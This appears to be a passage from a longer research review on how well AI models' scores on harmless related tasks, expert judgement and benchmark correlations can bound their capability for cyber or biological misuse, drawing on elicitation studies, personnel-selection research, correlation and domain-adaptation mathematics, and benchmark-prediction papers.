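SaferAI and its partners fixed several of these problems in a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. The risk model had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the size of the ransom. Each factor had five levels of AI capability, so an expert could be asked for up to 50 estimates, made over weeks instead of minutes. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also defines the hardest task an AI model can solve as one that it solves more than nine times out of ten while mostly failing at anything harder.

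The experts still disagreed when they had more time. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and varied more as the test tasks got harder. The researchers note that a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, which may partly explain the difference.

They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as might be expected if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range averaged 0.38 across experts, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every test task.

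Experts had the strongest doubts about shared skills at the final step, where the criminals negotiate a payment. Many found it hard to say what a model's success at technical tasks implied about its ability to negotiate. In the discussion, some argued that earlier models' abilities had tended to improve together, so a model that coded well also negotiated well. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and this can make a model much better at technical work without making it much better at writing. If that is right, experts who rely on their experience with older models could misjudge newer ones.

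The study also shows a weakness in the question experts were asked. They have to imagine a model that can solve a given task and every easier one, but real models can fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. OpenAI's Codex, running the o3 model, had solved five tasks from a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. In the researchers' ranking of 47 tasks by difficulty, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To fit the question's assumption, the researchers treated the model as able to solve the first 14 tasks, though it had solved only two of them. An expert who judged the imagined model perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the real one.

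Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree. In a comment on the online post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, however, one reader guessed that experts would do better if researchers told them everything a model can do and asked for the likely harm. Experts would then not have to imagine a model, but their answer would apply to only one model and would not show their reasoning about each step.

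Studies of biological risk have asked something closer to this direct question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The questions concerned the risk in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The fivefold rise suggests that the experts considered such capabilities highly relevant to misuse. But the estimate also depends on how many people would try and what would stop them, so it doesn't show how much skill the experts thought the test and the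 misuse have in common.

### How people generalise about AI models

These studies can't show whether the experts were right, because nobody knows the true answers. Research on harmless questions gives some idea of how people use an AI model's success on one question to predict its success on another.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such reasoning. People learned whether one question had been answered correctly, then judged what this implied about another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two general benchmarks. These judgements were consistent enough for a computer program to predict, but language models' performance often didn't match them. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to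 trust them with. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's impressive answers lead people to trust it on questions where it still fails.

Those models are now old, and the people were not specialists judging a misuse task. But the way people generalise has probably changed less than the models have, and the experts who were impressed by puzzles they found difficult seem to have reasoned similarly.

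A passed test may also mean something different for a model than for a person. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks, Vafa and Mullainathan (2025) point out that an exam can be short because people misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, so the examiner needs only enough questions to catch those misunderstandings. A model may misunderstand the subject in ways that no person would and still pass. The researchers asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then to use them. The models nearly always defined a concept correctly, but often failed to recognise or produce examples of it.

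This matters more for interpreting a model's successes than its failures. A model that passes a test designed for people may lack the wider skill a person would need to pass it, which would lead an evaluator to overstate the danger. But a model may also fail a test that looks easy and still manage something harder, as Zhou and colleagues noted. Experts should therefore hesitate to infer from such a failure that a model can't do harder tasks, even if they would infer that about a person.

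### The older record from personnel selection

Employers faced a similar problem long before AI. A company that had shown that a test predicts who will do well as a bank clerk might want to use it to hire insurance clerks without running a new study. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, set out when an employer could rely on evidence from one job to justify using a test for another.

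An employer could rely on an earlier study only if it had shown that the test predicted performance in the original job. The employer also needed an analysis of each job, showing that workers in both performed substantially the same major work behaviours, and evidence on whether the test was fair to people of different races, sexes and ethnic groups. Even then, the employer could not rely on the study if other differences between the two settings were likely to affect the result significantly.

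These conditions are stricter than the U.S. AI Safety Institute's rule in two ways. The job analysis must compare what workers do, not just the abilities the jobs seem to require. The guidelines also require employers to start from a measured link between test results and performance. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to take a test that has already predicted how well models break into real networks with the owners' permission, and use it to predict how well they break in without permission. An evaluator who relies on a related task often has only an expert's opinion that such a link exists.

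Expert judgment was fairly accurate in personnel selection. Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1983), in *Estimation of Employment Test Validities by Expert Judgment*, asked highly experienced personnel psychologists to estimate how well mental ability tests predicted success in various jobs. Large studies had already measured this. The pooled estimates were about as accurate as the results a company could expect from a sizeable study of its own workers.

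In *Estimation of Employment Test Validities by Less Experienced Judges*, Hirsh, Schmidt and Hunter (1986) asked the same kind of question of psychologists who had recently earned their doctorates. These psychologists made larger errors than experienced judges, although the average of several of their estimates could still be as accurate as a small study. A doctorate in the right subject evidently did not make up for a lack of long experience with this kind of judgement.

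There are good reasons to doubt that experts on AI misuse would do as well as the experienced psychologists:

- The psychologists had spent years reading studies that measured how well tests predict job performance, so they had learned from the answers to very similar questions. Experts on misuse rarely find out whether they were right, because nobody runs the misuse task.
- The pattern in which people's mental abilities go together is stable, whereas developers release new models every few months, and a change in training can alter which of a model's abilities go together.
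- The psychologists estimated a correlation, which says whether people who score higher on a test tend to do better at the job. An evaluator needs to know whether a particular model can do a particular task. A test can rank models perfectly and still leave open how high a score is dangerous.

Judging by this record, most experts on AI misuse are probably more like the newly qualified psychologists, who at least had a mature research literature to draw on.

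### Experts who know the misuse task but not the model

An expert who understands the misuse task may know little about AI models. Few people know both, and Murray and colleagues name this as a limitation of their ransomware study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, still lists how to elicit estimates from experts and how to validate them among the open questions.

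Checks on experts' knowledge of the misuse task do not show how accurately they judge its overlap with related tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a check in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed twelve probabilities, three of which had deliberately false figures and reasons. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the expert knew cybercrime well, but the figures described attacks without AI, and only one expert was tested.

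A more direct check would use pairs of harmless tasks. Researchers could tell experts how a model did on one task, ask them to predict its result on the other, and then run the test. Over many pairs, they could measure the average error, whether experts tend to overestimate or underestimate, and how often the actual result falls within the experts' ranges. They could then give more weight to the experts who did best, as is established practice in other fields. This is close to what Vaccaro and colleagues ask of proxy tasks, but it would also test the experts.

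The closest published attempt used panels of language models in place of human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst or security compliance officer, and showed them other AI systems' results on three cybersecurity benchmarks with one score removed. The panels had to predict the missing score. With the two strongest models as judges, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with errors of 12 to 20 points from guessing the other systems' average.

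Most of this test is easier than judging one task from another, because the panel could see how other systems had done on the same benchmark. The BountyBench part is closer to that kind of judgment. Ten systems each had three scores, for finding security flaws, exploiting them and repairing them, and the panel predicted one of a system's scores after seeing the other two. For the two strongest judges, the overall correlation between predictions and results was at least 0.95, but much of that came from knowing that some kinds of task are easier than others. Within a single kind of task, where the panel had to tell the systems apart, the correlation was 0.71.

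It fell to 0.30 when the panel saw only the numbers, without the names of the systems or descriptions of the tasks. Describing the benchmark without naming the systems hardly helped on any of the three benchmarks, and most of the improvement came from naming the systems. The BountyBench figures are rough because they cover only ten systems, and on the other two benchmarks, hiding the names also removed nearly everything that could distinguish one system from another. Still, the result supports the objection that knowing the task is not enough.

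The panels' stated ranges were less trustworthy than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score in 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is a serious weakness for setting a bound, which depends on the edge of the range.

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the five hacking puzzles from the SaferAI pilot. One panel, made of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came within 5 points of Group A on average, while the two human groups were almost 17 points apart. The model may share Group A's assumptions, so the match does not show that Group A was right. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but estimates up to 70 percent lower for quantities such as the number of attackers.

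Human forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, though for future models rather than from one task to another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared some of these forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. For Cybench, the source of the five puzzles, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Forecasters can evidently judge one field well and another badly in the same year, so researchers should test experts' accuracy on the kind of task they will be asked about.

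Even then, using the scores assumes that experts who judge harmless pairs well will judge misuse pairs equally well, which is another inference from a related task. The assumption is more reasonable if the two tasks in each harmless pair differ in the same way as the two in the misuse pair. For example, if the related task is a short puzzle and the misuse task is weeks of connected work, experts should be tested on predicting how models that solve short, harmless puzzles will do on long, harmless projects.

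## How the error grows as tasks become less alike

An expert who correctly judges how much two tasks overlap still has to turn that judgement into a range for the model's capability on the misuse task. The range has to be wider when the tasks are less alike. If the expert expresses the similarity as a correlation, they can use statistics to calculate the range.

The correlation r measures how closely scores on two tasks follow a straight-line relation across a group of models. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising line, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and negative if models that do better on one task tend to do worse on the other. To compare tests with different scales, statisticians convert scores to standard units by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. A model that scores −1 in these units is one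 standard deviation below average, and about 84 percent of models score higher if the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

### From a correlation to an upper limit

Let x be a model's score on the related task and m its score on the misuse task, both in standard units. Then

m = r × x + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is whatever affects the misuse score but does not show up in the related score. It averages 0, has a standard deviation of 1 and has no correlation with x. The best straight-line prediction of m is therefore r × x, and √(1 − r²) is the remaining spread, or the typical size of the error.

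If the errors are also normal, 95 percent of models with the same related score will have a misuse score below

r × x + 1.645 × √(1 − r²)

The table applies this to a model one unit below average on the related task (x = −1).

| Correlation r | Best prediction | Remaining spread | 95% upper limit | Share of all models below that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.44 | 33% |
| 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 57% |
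| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 82% |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 92% |

With no related test, the limit would be 1.64, so a correlation of 0.2 helps very little. The error grows fastest when the tasks first begin to differ. A drop in r from 1 to 0.95 raises the spread from 0 to 0.31, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.2 adds only 0.11. An evaluator needs a correlation of about 0.87 to halve the uncertainty about the misuse score, and one above 0.85 to conclude that this model is below average at the misuse task.

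In the row for r = 0.5, R-squared is 0.25, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a strong enough prediction. At that correlation, a model in the bottom sixth on the related task could still be in the top fifth on the misuse task. The standard may be reasonable for deciding which related tasks deserve more study, but it is too weak to establish that a model lacks the capability for misuse.

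The best prediction of a model's score on the misuse task is also closer to average than its score on the related task. An evaluator who assumes that a model one unit below average on the related task is also one unit below average on the misuse task will therefore tend to underestimate weak models. This error is in addition to any spread of actual scores around the prediction.

Converting the four upper limits from standard units to percentages also requires the average and standard deviation of models' scores on the misuse tasks. If models complete 40 percent of those tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the limits become 33, 43, 54 and 61 percent. But measuring the average, the standard deviation or r would require running the misuse tasks on a range of models. Evaluators instead have to take all three numbers from pairs of harmless tasks or get them from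 experts.

### Why relatedness does not chain

Evaluators may reason through an intermediate task. A written biology exam might predict how well a model does in a simulated laboratory, and its laboratory performance might predict how well it would do at a misuse task. The exam may still predict misuse much less well, because a high correlation between A and B and another between B and C do not guarantee one between A and C (Dubrovskiy, 2022, *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*).

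*When is correlation transitive*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, works out the limits. If A and B have correlation a, and B and C have correlation b, the correlation between A and C lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.8, then ab is 0.64 and the square root is 0.36, so A and C can correlate at anything from 0.28 to 1. The range is wide because B leaves part of A and part of C unexplained, and those parts might be the same, unrelated or opposed.

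For example, suppose task B needs coding and chemistry equally, task A needs only coding, and task C needs only chemistry. If skill in coding and skill in chemistry are uncorrelated across models, A and C each have a correlation of 0.71 with B but no correlation with each other.

The post shows that, without other information about the tasks, the best guess for the correlation between A and C is the product of the two known correlations, here 0.64. A model one unit below average on A would then have an upper limit of 0.62 on C, compared with 0.19 if A and C correlated at 0.8. At the bottom of the range, where the correlation is 0.28, the limit would be 1.30. Each further link increases the possible error. With three links of 0.8, the best guess falls to 0.51, and the true correlation could be as low as −0.35.

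We can also treat this as a distance between tasks, equal to 1 minus the size of their correlation. If A is 0.2 from B and B is 0.2 from C, A can still be 0.72 from C. Dubrovskiy proves that the distance from A to C is never more than twice the sum of the other two distances.

A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that people can make a better estimate than the product of the correlations if they know what causes them. If a single general ability drives AI models' scores on all three tasks, A and C may well correlate at 0.8 too. But if the misuse task also needs a special skill that the exam doesn't test, the correlation could be much lower. An evaluator who relies on a chain should therefore measure the correlation between the first and last tasks wherever harmless versions of both exist.

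### A bound from learning theory

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem under the name of domain adaptation. Someone trains a prediction rule on one kind of data, the source, and wants to use it on another, the target. A spam filter trained on one group's email, for example, may do worse on a new user's. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse:

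ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- h is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. It comes from a fixed family of possible rules.
- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates on the source and the target.
- d is the divergence between the source and target inputs. To find it, take any two rules in the family and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap that any pair of rules can produce.
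- λ is the error of the best joint predictor, which is the one rule in the family with the lowest total error on source and target together. It is the sum of that rule's two error rates.

On the target, h can be wrong only where the best joint predictor is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up proves the bound. For example, if a filter misclassifies 10 percent of source emails, ½d is 15 percentage points, and λ is 5 percentage points, then the filter misclassifies at most 30 percent of target emails.

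Evaluators can measure the source error. They can also estimate the divergence without knowing any right answers on the target, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does badly, the inputs are probably similar. But λ depends on the right answers for the target. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a rule from another source. Evaluators lack these data for misuse tasks.

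The researchers illustrated their theory with a program that learned to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones. The target was clothing reviews, and the sources included reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. As the theory predicts, error rates were higher for sources that they estimated to be further from clothing. But the numerical bound was useless, because for books and DVDs the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The researchers also ignored λ, which they had good reason to think was tiny because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. It is much harder to argue that λ is tiny for a misuse task.

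### How far the theorem applies to capability tests

One way to apply the theorem is to treat the AI model itself as the rule h, with the related task as the source and the misuse task as the target. The bound then limits how often the model fails at misuse, which gives a lower bound on its capability. To clear a model, an evaluator needs the opposite, a minimum failure rate. The theorem gives one as well, because neither d nor λ changes if source and target swap places:

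ε_T(h) ≥ ε_S(h) − ½d − λ

Suppose a model gets 40 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, ½d is 15 percentage points, and λ is 5 percentage points. Then it would get between 20 and 60 percent of the target questions wrong.

The theorem covers only rules with two possible answers, but planning an attack on a network is not a yes-or-no question. It is also hard to choose a suitable family of rules. A family rich enough to include large language models could probably distinguish almost any two sets of questions, which would push ½d towards its maximum of 100 percentage points. A simpler family would have a smaller divergence, but it might contain no rule that does well on both tasks, which would make λ large.

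The theorem fits better if h is the evaluator's method of predicting whether a model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues trained programs to make this prediction from demand ratings, with success and failure as the two classes. An evaluator could train such a program on harmless tasks, rate some misuse tasks without attempting them, and estimate how far apart the two sets of ratings are. But λ would still be unknown, and it could be large if success at the misuse task depends on something the ratings leave out, such as manual laboratory skill. So an evaluator is unlikely to get a usable number from the theorem.

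### When the measured correlation misleads

The correlation table is easier to use than the theorem, but the evaluator needs the right r. Evaluators usually estimate r from existing models, and the model they want to judge is new. Its training may have differed in a way that improved one skill without the other.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested how much this matters on ordinary benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a program to predict missing scores. For each of 27 newly released models, they trained the program only on data from before the release and gave it five of the new model's scores. The median error on the model's other scores was 4.83 percentage points, only slightly more than the 4.6 points when they hid scores from the full collection and predicted those. This suggests that new models mostly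 resemble old ones.

The result is less reassuring for misuse. Half the errors were larger than the median of 4.83 points, and an upper limit depends on the large errors. Predictions were also more reliable where the data included similar models and benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, whereas a misuse task usually has no scores.

A stricter check is to leave out every model from one developer, since a developer's models tend to share data and training methods. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this with 34 models from ten developers, predicting each developer's scores on hard science questions from its scores on software engineering. This check is more useful than an average over familiar models when an evaluator has a model from a new developer or one trained in a new way.

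#### Noisy scores

Random noise in the scores makes the correlation r look weaker than it is. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If two tests have reliabilities p and q, and their noise is independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(p × q).

Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that scores can move by 1 to 3 points when someone reruns a test, and by more than 5 points with a different harness, the software that presents the questions and collects the answers. If models' true scores on two tests have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, each test has a reliability of 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.9 between the tests is measured as 0.72. The spread left after predicting one test's scores from the other's then rises from 0.44 to 0.69 standard deviations.

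Some of that extra width is justified, because the new model's score on the related task will be noisy too. The rest makes the upper limit too high, which is safer than making it too low. Noise shared by both tests is more dangerous. If some developers use better prompts than others on every test, the scores will rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to skill, and the measured r will be too high.

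#### Models that are too alike, or too different

A correlation between two tasks looks weaker when the models tested are more alike. Suppose scores on a related task and a misuse task correlate at 0.8 across a wide range of models. In a subgroup whose scores on the related task vary only half as much, the same relation gives a correlation of about 0.55. The related task predicts misuse scores to within the same number of points as before, but the correlation is lower because those scores vary less within the subgroup.

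The reverse is a bigger risk for safety. If the evaluator adds enough old, weak models to double the variation, r rises from 0.8 to 0.94. Most models in the larger set do badly on both tests and the rest do well on both, so the scores correlate more strongly, but the prediction for a particular strong model is no better. Similarly, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds that a small sample of a benchmark agrees better with the full benchmark about which of two models is stronger when the models are further apart.

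Evaluators should therefore report both the correlation, r, and the typical error in percentage points among models about as capable as the new one. The table is safe to use only if its standard units are calculated from the same group of models as r.

The number of models also matters. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares evaluation methods on fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cites advice to use at least ten. With fifteen models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 if the true value is near zero. Fifteen is enough to tell strong agreement from none, but too few to set a reliable upper limit. By a standard calculation, an ordinary correlation of 0.8 among fifteen models has a 95 percent interval from about 0.49 to 0.93. For a model one unit below average on the related task, the upper limit could then be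 anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

#### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test that nearly every model passes provides little information about which model is better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), all the models scored between 90 and 95 percent on one part of a test, and the correlations with other benchmarks were relatively low. Minor fluctuations can easily reorder models whose scores are so close, so the low correlations do not show that the skills are unrelated.

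The same happens at the bottom of the scale. If every earlier model failed a misuse task completely, r is undefined, because identical scores have no variation to correlate. Scores on the related tasks may then rise for several generations of models before any model succeeds at the misuse task. A straight line fitted to the earlier results would predict that the failures continue.

Near either end of the scale, the errors are also unlikely to follow a normal curve. This matters most for evaluators who want more than 95 percent confidence. With a correlation of 0.8, going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises the upper limit from 0.19 to 0.60, even if the errors are normal. If large errors are more common than the normal curve implies, the true 99 percent limit will be higher than 0.60.

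### What more trials can and cannot fix

When a model completes 60 of 100 related tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind might be somewhat higher or lower than 60%. The difference is called sampling error, and its typical size is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent trials. Here that is 4.9 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks it would be 0.5 points.

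The error from dissimilarity is separate from sampling error. Suppose that success rates on the related task and the misuse task typically differ by 20 points, in an unknown direction. If the two errors are independent, the typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 20.6 points with 100 related tasks and 20.0 points with 10,000. Testing a hundred times as many tasks reduces the total error by only about half a point, although it makes the published margin of error around the related score ten times narrower.

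NIST's presentation of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Running the same 100 questions repeatedly improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy. Estimating generalized accuracy well also requires enough different questions, but neither measure describes the model's performance on a different task.

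*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the same point about security tests. If a model correctly answers 60 percent of the questions in a standard set, an evaluator can predict a similar result for other questions from that set. An attacker's tasks do not come from the set, so any prediction about them assumes that the test is a good proxy.

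Learning theory separates the errors in the same way. Tian (2024), in lecture slides on learning without target data, splits the extra error of a trained rule into three parts. The first comes from learning from a limited sample, and it shrinks as the source data grow. The other two do not depend on the amount of data. They are covariate shift, where the target inputs differ from the source inputs, and posterior drift, where the same input has a different right answer on the target.

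Adding different related tasks helps more than adding trials, but this too has a limit. Suppose an evaluator averages k related tasks, each of which correlates with the misuse task at r and with every other related task at c. The squared correlation between their average and the misuse task is

k × r² ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × c]

If r and c are both 0.5, one related task leaves a spread of 0.87 and ten leave 0.74. The spread never falls below 0.71, however many tasks the evaluator adds, because they all leave the same part of the misuse task untested. A related task that tests the missing part would reduce the spread far more than another of the same kind.

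Ben-David and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked how to combine a little target data with a lot of source data. For values chosen to resemble their product review data, the best strategy under their bound was to ignore the source data once there were about 3,130 target examples, even if its supply was infinite.

The number would be different for AI evaluations, but a small test on a similar task can be more accurate than a much larger test on a less similar one. Suppose a network's owner lets evaluators run 30 attempted break-ins, and success rates on that network typically differ from those in real attacks by 5 percentage points. With a success rate of 60 percent, the sampling error is about 9 points and the total error is about 10, half that of the test with 10,000 related tasks.

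## What comparisons across AI models show

To learn how well one task predicts another, an evaluator can start with AI models' existing scores. Researchers have compared such scores across dozens of models and tested whether they could predict scores they had set aside. They mostly used harmless tasks, so their results may overstate how accurately misuse capability can be predicted. In a few experiments, researchers have also changed one of a model's abilities without changing the others, which can break the usual link between tasks.

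### Predicting new tasks from a few common factors

Larger models trained on more data do better at most tasks. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. It usually holds only within one family of models, such as the different sizes of Meta's Llama 2, because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a formula that holds across families.

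"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered areas including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few combined ones, called components. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that differs most between models, and each later component accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation. The first accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97 percent of the variation.

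To predict a new task, Ruan and colleagues combined the three components in a formula whose simplest form is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components. The researchers choose α and the βs to fit the success rates of models that have already attempted the task. The predicted success rate follows an S-shaped curve, so it stays between 0 and 100 percent.

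In one study, researchers fitted a curve to results from 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The weaker models often did only slightly better than guessing, but the curve predicted fairly well where stronger models would begin to succeed. The method needs some models that beat guessing, so it can't help with a misuse task that every earlier model has failed or that nobody has tested.

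For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues also removed a benchmark of school mathematics problems from the predictors, because it might contain the same arithmetic and make their test too easy.

Their results on agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many rounds, are more relevant to misuse. Scores on simple question-and-answer benchmarks predicted the agent scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 well, even though all the models used for fitting were much weaker. Programming ability mattered a great deal to the predictions. Their accuracy is encouraging because the two kinds of task look quite different, but the researchers tested the predictions on only two models for one set of agent tasks and one model for the other, far too few to show how large the errors usually are.

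### What one general factor leaves out

Other researchers have also found that one factor dominates. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the first component as a measure of general capability, to test whether safety benchmarks actually measure that instead of safety. The table compares the paper's figure for chat models with those of other studies.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation that the first factor accounts for |
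|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 85% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 | 12 | 71% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |

The last row covers four subsets of models that all had scores on the same tests. Some of these subsets are tiny, and data from six models isn't enough to identify many separate factors, however many tests are used.

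A general capability factor that accounts for 71 percent of the variation in models' test scores still predicts the score on any one test only roughly. A typical test would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the factor, which leaves a spread of 0.54 standard deviations around the predicted score. If models' scores on the test have a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction based on perfect knowledge of a model's general capability would still typically be off by about 8 points.

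A single related task is an imperfect measure of general capability. The average correlation between pairs of the capability benchmarks was 0.675. At that correlation, if a model scores in the bottom sixth on one benchmark, an evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence has to allow that it could be better than about 70 percent of models on another.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor mostly stands in for the size of the AI model. Psychologists who look for common factors in people's test scores don't have this problem, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences a set of capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. When this statistical model is fitted to results from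 a large public leaderboard, the dominant factor disappears, and the model predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

If Kearns is right, the general factor is most useful for telling small models from large ones. The chat models that Ren and colleagues compared ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. An evaluator usually wants to compare a new model with rivals of about the same size, and the factor is probably much less useful for that.

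### Predicting the scores of recent models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a much more recent collection of scores, which includes models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 2,604 scores fill only 23 percent of the table of models and benchmarks. Their program estimates scores from each model's average level and each benchmark's difficulty, then corrects the estimates using two common factors. It put two models in the right order 92 percent of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, but a correct ranking doesn't show whether a model has passed a capability threshold.

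For newly released models, they counted the scores they had given the program as errors of zero, so their median errors understate how far off its predictions were. The median was 9.2 points when the program had one of the new model's scores, about 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. If a model has 21 known scores and the program receives ten, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest error among the eleven scores the program had to predict. New models may therefore resemble old ones less closely than these medians suggest.

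Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with the first factor, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The second factor separated different kinds of task, with coding tests and tests with very long documents at one end, and web research, competition mathematics and a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberGym at the other.

This complicates using ordinary coding as the related task for hacking. If two models have the same general capability, the one that does relatively better on the coding tests should do relatively worse on CyberGym. The pattern may partly reflect age, since the models nearest the coding end all came out in 2025 or earlier and two of the mathematics contests at the other end are from 2026. It may also reflect how much developers trained their models for each kind of task. Most of the scores in the table were also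 missing, so the researchers had to fill them in before calculating the factors.

#### Subject matter was a poor guide

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed different kinds of evidence and reran the program to find out what makes a benchmark predictable. When they removed every benchmark whose correlation with the target was at least 0.85, the prediction errors grew significantly. They found no significant change when they instead removed every benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests. They tried this on 43 benchmarks, so they could have missed a small effect.

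This result is a problem for judging capability for misuse. Without scores on the misuse task, an evaluator can't look for tasks that correlate closely with it and has to choose related tasks by what they seem to have in common with it. The most obvious similarity is a shared subject.

The program needed to learn from recent models as well as similar ones, and it did worse when it learned only from the oldest third. Its typical error was about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable one. Evaluators rarely run misuse tests, so the results they have are likely to come from old models, few of them similar to a new one.

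A language model can make such predictions too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. Lorenz and Fritz also found that their panels relied heavily on names, so part of this skill seems to come from knowledge of particular models.

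### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues tested whether hazardous abilities are related to general ones by correlating their measure of general capability with a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model. The correlation was significantly negative for measures of weaponisation risk, meaning that models that were better at ordinary tests also tended to look more hazardous.

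The researchers also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with general capability, which is another reason to check experts' impressions against scores.

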